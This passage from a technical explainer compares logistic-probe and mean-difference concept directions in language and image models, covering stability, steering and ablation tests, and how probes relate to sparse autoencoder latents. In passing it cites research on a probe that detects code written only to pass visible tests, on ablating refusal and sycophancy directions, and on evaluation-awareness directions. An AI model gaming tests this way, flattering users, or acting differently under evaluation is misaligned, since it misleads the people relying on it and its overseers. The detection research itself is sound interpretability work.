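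*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* avoids the overlap. Its data are pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. Ten topics served to choose a layer. The researchers repeatedly divided the other 15 into groups of seven and eight, fitted a direction to each group, and computed the signed cosine between the two. The probes used standardised activations and C = 1, which for about 60 texts is a λ of about 0.017. Some of the results at the last token were:

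| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean-difference agreement | Probe agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, English | 100% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 12B, English | 99% | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Hausa | 81% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Yoruba | 63% | 0.11 | −0.02 |

On English, a probe classifies Gemma 4 12B's activations almost perfectly, but two probes trained on different topics are typically 67 degrees apart. The accuracy figures come from a separate probe trained on the ten selection topics. Across all 23 usable combinations of model, language and token choice, agreement between probes ranged from −0.04 to 0.68, and mean-difference directions agreed better in every case. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose the layers where it was most stable and didn't tune the probe's penalty.

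These measurements also show that real activations differ greatly from the idealised model. In that model, mean differences from 60 texts would have a cosine of 0.02 even with only 1,500 dimensions, but the measured values for English were 0.74 to 0.88. Real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and pleased and annoyed messages are much further apart than the two halves of a single Gaussian cloud. The formula for two probes still helps explain why they disagree, but n/d can't be used to predict how much they disagree.

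### More examples and stronger penalties

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors, which use random examples as negatives. Because concept examples are scarce and random ones plentiful, they held the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of an L2-regularised logistic probe's weights falls in proportion to 1/N.

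They tested this on image, table and text models, and on models that combine images and text. For each N from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 vectors, each using a different set of N random examples, and added up the variances of the weights. At one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, the best-fitting curve for the logistic probe was 4.02/N + 0.12. On this curve, the variance falls from 0.52 at N = 10 to 0.13 at N = 300, a factor of four instead of the thirty that 1/N alone would give. For the mean difference, the curve was 2.42/N with almost no constant term, so its variance fell about thirtyfold. They recommend that anyone who needs a stable direction use the mean difference with as many random examples as possible.

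Wenkmann and Garreau also compared C = 0.25, 1 and 4 on a small network that predicts income from census data. The strongest penalty, C = 0.25, gave the least variable weights, and variability fell as N grew at all three settings. However, they measured the variability of the weights without scaling them to unit length. A stronger penalty shortens the weight vector, which lowers this variability even if the direction is no steadier. The result agrees with RAPTOR's comparison of tuned and fixed penalties, but it is weaker evidence about direction and comes from one tabular dataset.

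A score computed from a stable vector can still be unstable. Kim and colleagues' score is the share of pictures on which a step along the vector has a positive effect. Its variance often stopped falling as the number of random examples, N, grew, because on some pictures the effect is close to zero and a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several runs with fewer random examples each.

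### Stable but wrong

Resampling reveals only errors that change from sample to sample. In Wenkmann and Garreau's theory, the limiting vector depends on the concept examples only through their average and number. If most of 30 horse pictures include a fence, adding random pictures makes the vector converge to a direction that includes the fence.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* reports that, for Yoruba text in AfroLlama, a language model for African languages, the most stable mean-difference direction for sentiment was at layer 2, with an agreement of 0.943 between separate groups of topics. The researchers also computed a direction for sentence length by contrasting pairs with many words and pairs with few. The two directions had an absolute cosine of 0.997, so the apparent sentiment direction was almost exactly a length direction. To exclude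 such directions, the researchers accepted a layer only if this cosine was below 0.15, and no layer of AfroLlama passed for Yoruba with activations averaged over tokens. The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it between 0.10 and 0.25 changed the chosen layer, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 combinations.

A direction can also be stable within one source of text but change when the source changes. For Hausa and Yoruba, the median cosine between the mean-difference direction from native writing and the one from human translations of English messages was 0.34. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness also changed a lot with the prompt's wording, but resampling only the tasks would have made them look almost perfectly stable.

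### A practical check

Anyone who reports a probe direction can measure its stability at little cost:

1. Divide the data into two halves at random, and keep everything that belongs together (paraphrases, pairs, texts on one topic) in the same half. The unit to divide should be whatever the direction is supposed to generalise over, such as prompt wordings.
2. Repeat the whole fit on each half, including standardisation and the choice of λ. Each half has fewer examples, so state whether λ or C stayed fixed or was tuned again.
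3. Convert both weight vectors to the original activation coordinates, scale them to length one, and compute their signed cosine.
4. Repeat this for 20 to 100 divisions. Report the mean and range beside the accuracy on new examples, with the same figures for the mean difference.

If there is too little data to split in half, refitting the probe on overlapping subsamples is better than nothing, but the directions will agree partly because the subsamples share examples. Shuffling the labels once and repeating the refits with those same shuffled labels gives a baseline for how much agreement comes from the overlap alone.

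A direction fitted to all the data varies less from sample to sample than one fitted to half of it. If directions fitted to the two halves have a mean cosine of r, and doubling the data halves σ² without changing α, then directions fitted to two independent full-size samples would have a cosine of about 2r/(1 + r). For r = 0.5 this is about 0.67, and the full-data direction would have a cosine of about √0.67 ≈ 0.82 with the direction that unlimited data from the same source would give. The formula is only an approximation for logistic probes, and it ignores any bias.

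A low cosine can come from coordinates that barely affect the scores. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) therefore compares refits with a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. For the previous section's weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), the ordinary cosine is 0.71, but the weighted cosine is above 0.9999 if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Σ should be the covariance within each class, because any two accurate probes have correlated scores when the classes are pooled. The weighted cosine is the right measure if the direction will only be used for classification, while the ordinary cosine is the right one for steering or for comparison with SAE latents.

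## Reading a concept and changing it need different directions

A classifier works best along the direction where the two classes' scores overlap least. Changing a concept without changing anything else requires moving activations along the concept direction. The two directions usually differ because a good classifier also has to cancel out whatever else makes the scores vary.

### Why the best probe tilts

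In the simplest case, described by Marks and Tegmark, a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. The unrelated feature varies in the same way among true and false statements, so it is not a confound. A logistic probe still tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature's effect on its output.

Suppose the unrelated feature is formality. A true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it. A formal statement adds (1.2, 1.6) and an informal one subtracts it.

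| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| True, informal | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| False, formal | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| False, informal | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

Classifying by the truth direction (1, 0) gets two of the four statements wrong. Classifying by the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away, gets all four right. This second direction is perpendicular to the formality direction, so formality cannot affect the scores. The mean difference, (2, 0), points along the truth direction because formality averages out within each class. If models store features in superposition, overlaps like the one between the truth and formality directions should be common.

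Adding the tilted vector (0.8, −0.6) to an activation makes it represent the statement as more true, but also as less formal. This is because the vector equals 1.25 times the truth direction (1, 0) minus 0.75 times the formality direction (0.6, 0.8).

Even so, the mean difference may not be the stronger steering vector. A later layer might read truth by taking the dot product of the activation with some vector r. A step of fixed length then has the most effect when it points along r, and r may tilt away from formality just as the probe does. The argument for the mean difference is that it reproduces the shift between false and true statements without changing formality.

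### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In their first example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), but the best filter is (1, −1), which gives the second sensor as much weight as the first even though that sensor records none of the brain signal.

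A probe's weight vector is a filter, and there is a formula for its pattern. Let s = w·x be the probe's score, with activations and scores centred on zero. Split each activation into a part proportional to the score and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score:

x = as + remainder

Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(x, s) = a Var(s). Since Cov(x, s) = Σw, where Σ is the covariance of all the activations with both classes pooled,

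a = Σw / Var(s)

For the four statements above, Σ = [[2.44, 1.92], [1.92, 2.56]]. Multiplying it by the filter w = (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.8, 0). The scores are all 0.8 or −0.8, so their variance is 0.64. Dividing by this variance gives the pattern (1.25, 0), which points in the truth direction. Scoring each text and taking the covariance of each coordinate with the scores gives the same product without computing the whole matrix Σ. The pattern and the filter point the same way only if w is an eigenvector of Σ.

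Using the labels in place of the scores gives Cov(x, y), which is proportional to the mean difference, so the mean difference is the pattern of the label itself. Sadeghi and Becker note that the transform gives the same direction for the unpenalised probe on Gaussian classes, since multiplying Σ⁻¹Δ by the covariance gives back Δ up to scale. Someone who has the labelled examples can compute the mean difference directly, but the transform is useful when a probe's training labels are unavailable. Haufe and colleagues also suggest reversing the transform when the pattern a is already known, since w = Σ⁻¹a gives a filter suited to new data with different interfering signals.

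The quality of a pattern is limited by the quality of the score used to compute it. The earlier two-dimensional example, with Δ = (1, 0) and within-class variances of 9.25 and 0.25, shows the effect of applying the transform to a penalised probe. The angles assume balanced classes.

| Squared-loss λ | Angle from probe to Δ | Angle from pattern to Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36° | 0° |
| 0.1 | 35° | 6° |
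| 1 | 32° | 30° |
| 10 | 15° | 46° |
| 100 | 2° | 49° |

As the penalty gets stronger, the probe moves towards the mean difference, but its pattern moves away from the mean difference. This happens because the penalised probe no longer cancels the interfering feature, so its score varies with that feature. The transform includes everything that varies with the score, so the pattern includes the interfering feature too. Applying the transform to a heavily penalised probe, or to the mean difference itself, therefore makes the direction worse.

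Haufe and colleagues tested the method on simulated 64-channel recordings with a known true pattern. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise, and the distractor overlapped with part of the signal. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, the weights of an unpenalised logistic classifier had a mean correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A cross-validated L2 penalty raised this to 0.76. Converting the weights to patterns gave correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, whichever penalty they used, and the covariance of each channel with the label did equally well.

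All the filters put large weights on a region that contained only the distractor. These weights were consistent enough across datasets to pass a significance test, so a stable weight is not evidence that the concept is present in that coordinate. Regularisation and correlated sources can also affect the sign of a pattern entry, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses the transform but interprets only the size of each entry.

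### Image networks with a known concept direction

In language models the true concept direction is usually unknown, so it is hard to tell which estimate is closer to it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoided this problem by editing images. They stamped a time onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed one body part of cartoon birds. The difference between a network's activations with and without the edit gives the concept direction for that image.

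For two classes, the pattern vector is the difference between the class means. On all three datasets tested, this vector had a higher cosine similarity with the concept direction than the weights of a support vector machine did, at every convolutional layer of VGG16, a standard image network. The support vector machine separated the classes better. Logistic regression and other linear classifiers showed the same general trend.

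One weakness of filters is their sensitivity to feature scaling. If one coordinate of the activations is multiplied by 1,000, the mean difference in that coordinate grows by the same factor, but the unpenalised logistic weight shrinks by it. If both vectors were originally (1, 1), they would become (1000, 1) and (0.001, 1), which are almost perpendicular. Scaling the features before the fit brought the filters closer to the concept direction, but the mean difference was still closer. Pahde and colleagues also list sensitivity to penalty strength as a weakness of filters, especially when data is scarce. Their toy experiments vary the noise and the random seed instead, so they indicate little about the size of the penalty's effect.

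They then used the vectors to repair networks that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. They fine-tuned each network with an extra loss that discouraged it from using activations along the vector. Accuracy on timestamped images was as follows:

| Network | No repair | Logistic vector | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
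| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The mean difference helped most in all three networks, but in ResNet18 it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. On brightened X-rays, ResNet18 did better with the logistic vector than with the mean difference (0.74 against 0.67). Pahde and colleagues recommend the mean difference for tasks that depend on the direction, but accept that filters may be better for deciding whether a concept is present.

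### The causal test on LLaMA-2

The best-known comparison on language models is Marks and Tegmark's from 2023. They trained probes on one kind of statement, then added the probes' vectors to the model's activations while the model classified statements of another kind. Each prompt contained two labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added the vectors at the end of the third statement.

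The outcome was the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They expressed the change as a normalised indirect effect, which is 0 if adding the vector does nothing and 1 if it makes the model call false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if the difference averages −0.6 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones, a vector that raises it to 0 on false statements has an effect of 0.5. To make the model call true statements false, they subtracted the vector.

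| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
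| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference had a far larger effect than the logistic vector, although the probes trained on true and false statements classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference in effect was much smaller, and for both sets of city statements the logistic vector was slightly better at turning true into false. The mean difference had a larger effect than the logistic vector in 14 of 16 cases, counting two more training sets of number comparisons.

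Marks and Tegmark don't mention a penalty or any tuning for their logistic regression. Their explanation of the tilt assumes the probe converges to the max-margin direction, which it does as the penalty approaches zero. The 13B model has more dimensions than the cities data has statements, so the training data was almost certainly separable and the direction depended on a setting they didn't report. A tuned, stronger penalty would probably have moved the probe towards the mean difference and might have narrowed the gap.

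The vectors also had different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each one so that adding it would move its own probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For the mean-difference probe, this vector is the full mean difference. For the logistic probe, its length is the mean difference's length times the cosine between the two directions. If that cosine were 0.3, the logistic vector would be 30% as long. The low numbers at 13B could therefore come from a worse direction, a shorter vector or both.

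In any causal test, a large effect shows that a vector influences the output, but not that it represents the intended concept. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text were unreliable truth detectors, yet the mean difference between the two kinds of text had an effect of 0.70 at 13B (last rows of the table). Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on the vocabulary statements, so a vector for likelihood may also change the answer.

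### Steering at matched strength

Later work chooses the step size more carefully. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the same multiplier had effects of very different sizes across probes, so it sets the step size separately for each probe. It also compares the change in log-probability for correct tokens with the change for random tokens, which distinguishes an effect on truth from a general disruption of the output.

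Sadeghi and Becker instead compare the steering effects of different directions when each changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount. They measure this change by running the model with and without the vector and averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token predictions, which is zero if the vector changes nothing. This is fairer than comparing vectors of equal length, because a model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. They point out, however, that two vectors that change predictions on neutral text equally can still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

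Probe-based directions sometimes steer better than directions based on mean differences. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain text. The direction that best separated the classes was Σ⁻¹Δ, the mean difference corrected for covariance, but steering with it reached a success score of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. An equal-weight average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, reached 0.530. No single probe accounted for this gain. A logistic probe trained on all the conflicts together steered badly, and at one setting 98.3% of the model's outputs were repetition loops.

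The poor result for Σ⁻¹Δ fits the argument about filters. The good result for the averaged probes is harder to explain, because each of them is a filter too. Each probe's direction may be tilted to cancel interference specific to its own conflict, and averaging may remove most of these tilts while keeping what the probes share. The experiment did not test the plain mean difference, so it is unclear whether that would have done even better.

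*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests that logistic regression may be preferable where the classes overlap, since it then finds the more discriminative direction. The tilted-probe argument suggests the opposite for steering, because a probe gains most from cancelling other features when the classes overlap. Gao and colleagues' RAPTOR also uses the tuned probe direction as its steering vector. One clear use of a probe in steering is deciding when to intervene. Two methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* use the logistic decision boundary to choose which tokens to change.

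### Removing a direction

Another causal test removes a direction instead of adding it. For a vector v of length one, the intervention replaces each activation x with

x − (v·x)v

which sets the component along v to zero. If a behaviour depends on that component, it should become rarer. This tests necessity, whereas adding a vector tests only whether a large enough push can change the behaviour.

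Marks and Tegmark show that the mean difference is the only single direction whose removal can leave a linear classifier trained on the concept labels with nothing to use. But the model may still use information that such a classifier cannot.

Experiments that an independent researcher posted on a forum in 2026 compared the two methods on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher removed either the mean difference or a cross-validated logistic direction:

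| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Less refusal | Less refusal |
| Gemma 2, refusal | 3 points more refusal | Less refusal |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No reduction | No reduction at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

In the first three rows, both directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, so their detection scores didn't indicate which one would fail. On Mistral, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

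The proposed explanation is that a mean difference can contain a confound, such as formality or length, that varies a lot within each class and also differs between the classes. Suppose the class means differ by 1 along the concept and by 3 along a perpendicular confound, so the mean difference is (1, 3). Projecting that direction out of an activation of (1, 0) leaves (0.9, −0.3), which keeps 90% of the concept component.

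The post corrects the mean difference by first removing the direction of greatest within-class variance and then recomputing it. On Gemma 2, removing this corrected direction cut refusal by 17 percentage points. The post recommends the corrected direction whenever its cosine with the plain mean difference is below 0.80, but that threshold comes from the same data as the results. The experiments cover only two behaviours, so they are better evidence that either method can fail than that either is generally superior. Removing a direction may also have no effect even if the model uses it, since later layers can sometimes rebuild what was removed.

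### When the mean difference fails

The mean difference recovers the concept direction in Marks and Tegmark's example because formality is independent of truth. If another feature correlates with the label, its average differs between the two classes, so the mean difference includes it. A probe can then give a better estimate of the concept direction.

Suppose the concept adds or subtracts (1, 0), a cue adds or subtracts (0, 1), and the two agree in 90% of examples. The positives average (1, 0.8) and the negatives (−1, −0.8), so the mean difference is 39 degrees from the concept direction. The max-margin direction is exactly (1, 0), because the conflict cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), matter as much to the margin as the common ones. Real activations are noisier, and a probe will usually put some weight on a cue that improves its predictions. If the data has no conflict cases, both methods give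 the direction (1, 1).

When the classes have different covariances, one fixed shift can match their averages but not the shapes of their distributions. Suppose a model refuses for two kinds of reason, with half the refusals at (1, 2) and half at (1, −2), while all compliant examples lie at (0, 0). The mean difference is (1, 0). Adding it to a compliant example gives (1, 0), which is halfway between the two groups and unlike any real refusal. If a concept changes only the spread of the activations, the mean difference is zero. The covariance transform doesn't solve this either, because the best classifier for such classes is generally not linear.

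In the refusal example, each individual shift has a cosine of only 0.45 with the mean difference. Disagreement of this kind predicted less reliable steering in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), which tested mean-difference vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was also less reliable where the positives and negatives were poorly separated along the mean difference. Both the agreement between individual differences and the separation can be measured before steering.

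Braun found that steering vectors trained with different prompts had clearly different directions but performed similarly overall. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify which direction the model uses to represent the concept.

### What a stronger penalty can repair

A stronger penalty moves the probe towards the mean difference, so it helps the direction only if the mean difference is closer to the concept direction. It helps in the two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0), where the interfering feature is independent of the label. In the example where a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, a stronger penalty makes the angle larger:

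| Squared-loss λ | Angle from probe to concept direction |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 10° |
| 1 | 30° |
| 10 | 38° |
| 100 | 39° |

The L2 penalty corrects the tilt in the probe's direction that comes from a feature independent of the concept, though it lowers accuracy, but it causes the error when the feature is a cue correlated with the concept. A labelled dataset alone isn't enough to determine which case applies, because that depends on which features belong to the concept. Examples where the cue and the concept disagree, or edited pairs of texts, can help distinguish the two cases.

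Even when the features are independent, a strong penalty is an indirect way to get the mean difference, which can be computed directly. If the activations are standardised, a strong penalty instead leads to the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance. A moderate penalty can make the filter less noisy, and also the pattern computed from it with the covariance transform, as long as the probe still cancels the main interfering features. Haufe and colleagues recommend applying prior assumptions about the concept, such as sparsity, to the pattern instead of the weights, because a sparse filter can have a dense pattern and vice versa.

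λ is usually chosen by held-out accuracy, AUROC or log loss, which also favours reading because these metrics improve when a probe cancels interference, regardless of how that changes its angle with the concept direction. Someone who needs both a detector and a steering vector should therefore choose them separately. The tuned probe can serve as the detector. Candidates for the steering vector should include the mean difference and probes at several penalty strengths, compared by how much each changes the behaviour at equal disturbance on prompts not used to fit them.

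## Comparing a probe direction with SAE latents as vectors

A probe trained on labels and an SAE trained without them can each produce a vector for the same concept. Because the two methods fail in different ways, agreement between them is some evidence for both. To compare them, a researcher converts the probe's weights to raw activation coordinates and computes the probe's cosine with every encoder and decoder vector in the SAE. The researcher then checks whether the largest cosines are higher than expected by chance, and intervenes on the latents that match best.

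### Preparing the comparison

An SAE takes in the raw activations of one layer, so the probe has to come from the same layer. If the probe was fitted to standardised activations, each weight also has to be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation to return the probe to the raw scale. Some SAEs also rescale their inputs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) multiplies all activations by one constant during training and folds it back into the weights afterwards. A single constant doesn't change cosines, but a separate constant for each coordinate would.

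It is also worth checking that the SAE preserves what the probe reads. An SAE splits each activation into decoder vectors, a constant and an error, so the probe's score splits in the same way:

w·x + b = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·b_dec + w·error + b

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder vector. If the probe separates the classes mainly through the error term, comparing it with latents cannot explain how it separates them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a published Qwen3 8B probe that detects code written only to pass the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of the probe's margin, and the other 74% was in the error term. Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones.

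### Why encoder and decoder give different answers

An SAE latent uses its encoder vector to compute a value from the activation, as a probe uses its direction, and then adds a multiple of its decoder vector to the reconstruction. In the terms of the previous section, probe directions and encoder vectors are filters, and decoder vectors are patterns. A probe direction should therefore resemble the encoder vector of the matching latent, and a mean difference should resemble its decoder vector.

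The earlier example with truth along (1, 0) and formality along (0.6, 0.8) shows the difference. Imagine an SAE that has learned both features perfectly, and ignore its thresholds. Its decoder vectors are the two feature directions. Its truth encoder has to respond to truth but not to formality, so it points along (0.8, −0.6), and for the same reason its formality encoder points along (0, 1). The cosines are:

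| Direction | Truth encoder | Truth decoder | Formality encoder | Formality decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The probe direction and the mean difference both match the truth latent best, but each also has a misleading cosine with the formality latent. The probe has a cosine of −0.60 with the formality encoder, although formality has no effect on the probe's score. The mean difference has a cosine of 0.60 with the formality decoder, although formal statements are equally common in both classes.

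The dot product w·dᵢ is exactly how much the probe's score rises when latent i's activation rises by one, so it shows which latents affect the probe. The cosine between w and a latent's encoder vector is a better guide to which latent detects the same thing as the probe.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) argue for treating a latent as its encoder and decoder vectors together, instead of its decoder vector alone. They found that the two vectors are closely aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many of the SAEs' encoder vectors matched a coherent group of input tokens, while almost no decoder vectors matched a group of output tokens. In the late layers it was the other way round.

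The sign of the cosine matters too, because a latent's activation can't be negative. Suppose a model stores two features in opposite directions, u and −u. A latent with decoder vector u has an absolute cosine of 1 with both, but it fires for only one of them. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such cases in a toy model with known features. Of 22 features that matched a decoder vector with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, two had a latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, the count was 17 of 22. Some of these latents were useless for detecting the feature, but their decoder vectors could still steer the model when used with the right sign.

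### How large a cosine chance produces

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random vector's cosine with a probe is typically about 1/√2304 = 0.02 in size. But someone who searches a whole dictionary for the best match should compare it with the largest random cosine. For m random vectors in d dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is roughly

√(2 ln(2m) / d)

which gives 0.095 for 16,384 vectors. This formula runs slightly high, and the typical value is about 0.09. A wider dictionary hardly changes it, since a million random vectors would give about 0.10.

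Real dictionaries aren't random, so 0.09 is a minimum requirement. For example, SAEs can mix correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this in a toy model with five perpendicular features. The first tended to occur with each of the others, and two features were active at once on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included a positive component of the first, so a perfect probe for the first feature would have a positive cosine with all five latents. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative. In the two language models tested, latents detected concepts best at an L0 of about 200, but many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

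Some latents also match many unrelated concepts. When Bal searched an SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, a handful of decoder vectors were the nearest match for dozens of them. Repeating the search with other probes, some trained on unrelated concepts and some on shuffled labels, is therefore a better baseline than random vectors. These probes should use the same activations and the same λ as the original. If the top latent for a truth probe also ranks first for a "written in French" probe, the match is poor evidence that the latent represents truth.

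### Feature splitting

Even a good SAE may have no single latent for a concept that a probe detects easily. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a concept with indisputable labels. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter, and trained a logistic probe for each letter on the activations at the word's token. For each probe, they picked the latent whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with the probe direction. Usually one or two latents had clearly higher similarity than the rest. Training an L1-penalised probe on the latents and taking the one with the largest weight gave nearly the same results.

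The SAE latents were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of positive examples on which it fires). No SAE matched the probes' F1. Latents in very sparse SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while latents in dense SAEs tended to have the reverse.

Part of the reason is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among narrower latents. In one SAE at layer 0, the probe for the letter L matched two latents, one for lowercase l and one for capital L. Using both latents instead of one raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. This kind of splitting does little harm if someone notices it.

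However, splitting lowers every cosine. If a probe direction lies midway between two perpendicular latents, its cosine with each is 0.71. With k such latents it is 1/√k, which falls to the chance level of 0.09 at about 120 latents. A feature with more than one dimension can split into many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified 77 latents that respond to the names of months in an SAE for Mistral 7B, a model that arranges the months in a ring. They also proved that if only one latent is active at a time, the number needed to cover a two-dimensional feature grows at least in proportion to 1/error.

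### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Another latent, 1085, fires on variants of "short". Its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the two add about the same amount along the probe direction.

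To find out whether the model uses this small component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the model's score for the right letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong letters. On "short", removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder vector, even though a cosine of 0.12 means that this direction makes up only 1.4% of the vector's squared length. Keeping only the latents with high cosines would therefore have excluded the one that carries the concept for this word.

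SAEs learn to do this because it makes them sparser. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and c a perpendicular direction for "short", both of length one. The word "short" has the activation a + c. An SAE that represents each concept separately uses two latents on this word. Absorption gets the same reconstruction from one:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Cosine of a with encoder | Cosine of a with decoder |
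|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | a − c | a | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| "Short" | c | c + a | 0.00 | 0.71 |

On "short", the first encoder gives 1 − 1 = 0, so its latent is inactive. The second gives 1, so its latent adds c + a to the reconstruction. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. Absorption then cuts the average number of active latents for this pair from 0.30 to 0.25. They proved that, for weights of this form and an L1 penalty, the loss falls as absorption increases. In toy SAEs where the general feature varied in strength, absorption was only partial, and the general latent still fired weakly alongside the specific one.

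The table shows another way encoder and decoder searches can disagree. Comparing a with the encoders finds only the general latent. Comparing it with the decoders finds both latents, but gives the general one a cosine of 1, which doesn't reveal that it skips "short". *HiPACE* (2026) points out that papers use "absorption" to mean three different things: that the dictionary lacks a vector aligned with the general concept, that a more specific latent fires on a given input, or that a latent skips some members of its concept. Cosines can show only whether the first is true.

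Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count was conservative because it included only cases where the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent had a dominant effect.

### A probe as the ground truth

SAEBench, a set of eight tests for SAEs, includes absorption. It trains a logistic probe for each first letter and treats these probes as "ground truths for the feature directions in the model". The original test relied on setting latents to zero, which stops working at around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B because attention has by then moved the letter to the final token. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how much each latent adds along the probe direction p, where a latent's contribution is its activation times d·p. They apply the formula to words that the probe classifies correctly and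 where the main latents contribute less than the activation's full projection on p:

absorption score = A / (A + M)

M is the contribution of the concept's main latents, and A is the sum of the positive contributions from other latents. If M is 2 and A is 6, the score is 6 / (2 + 6) = 0.75.

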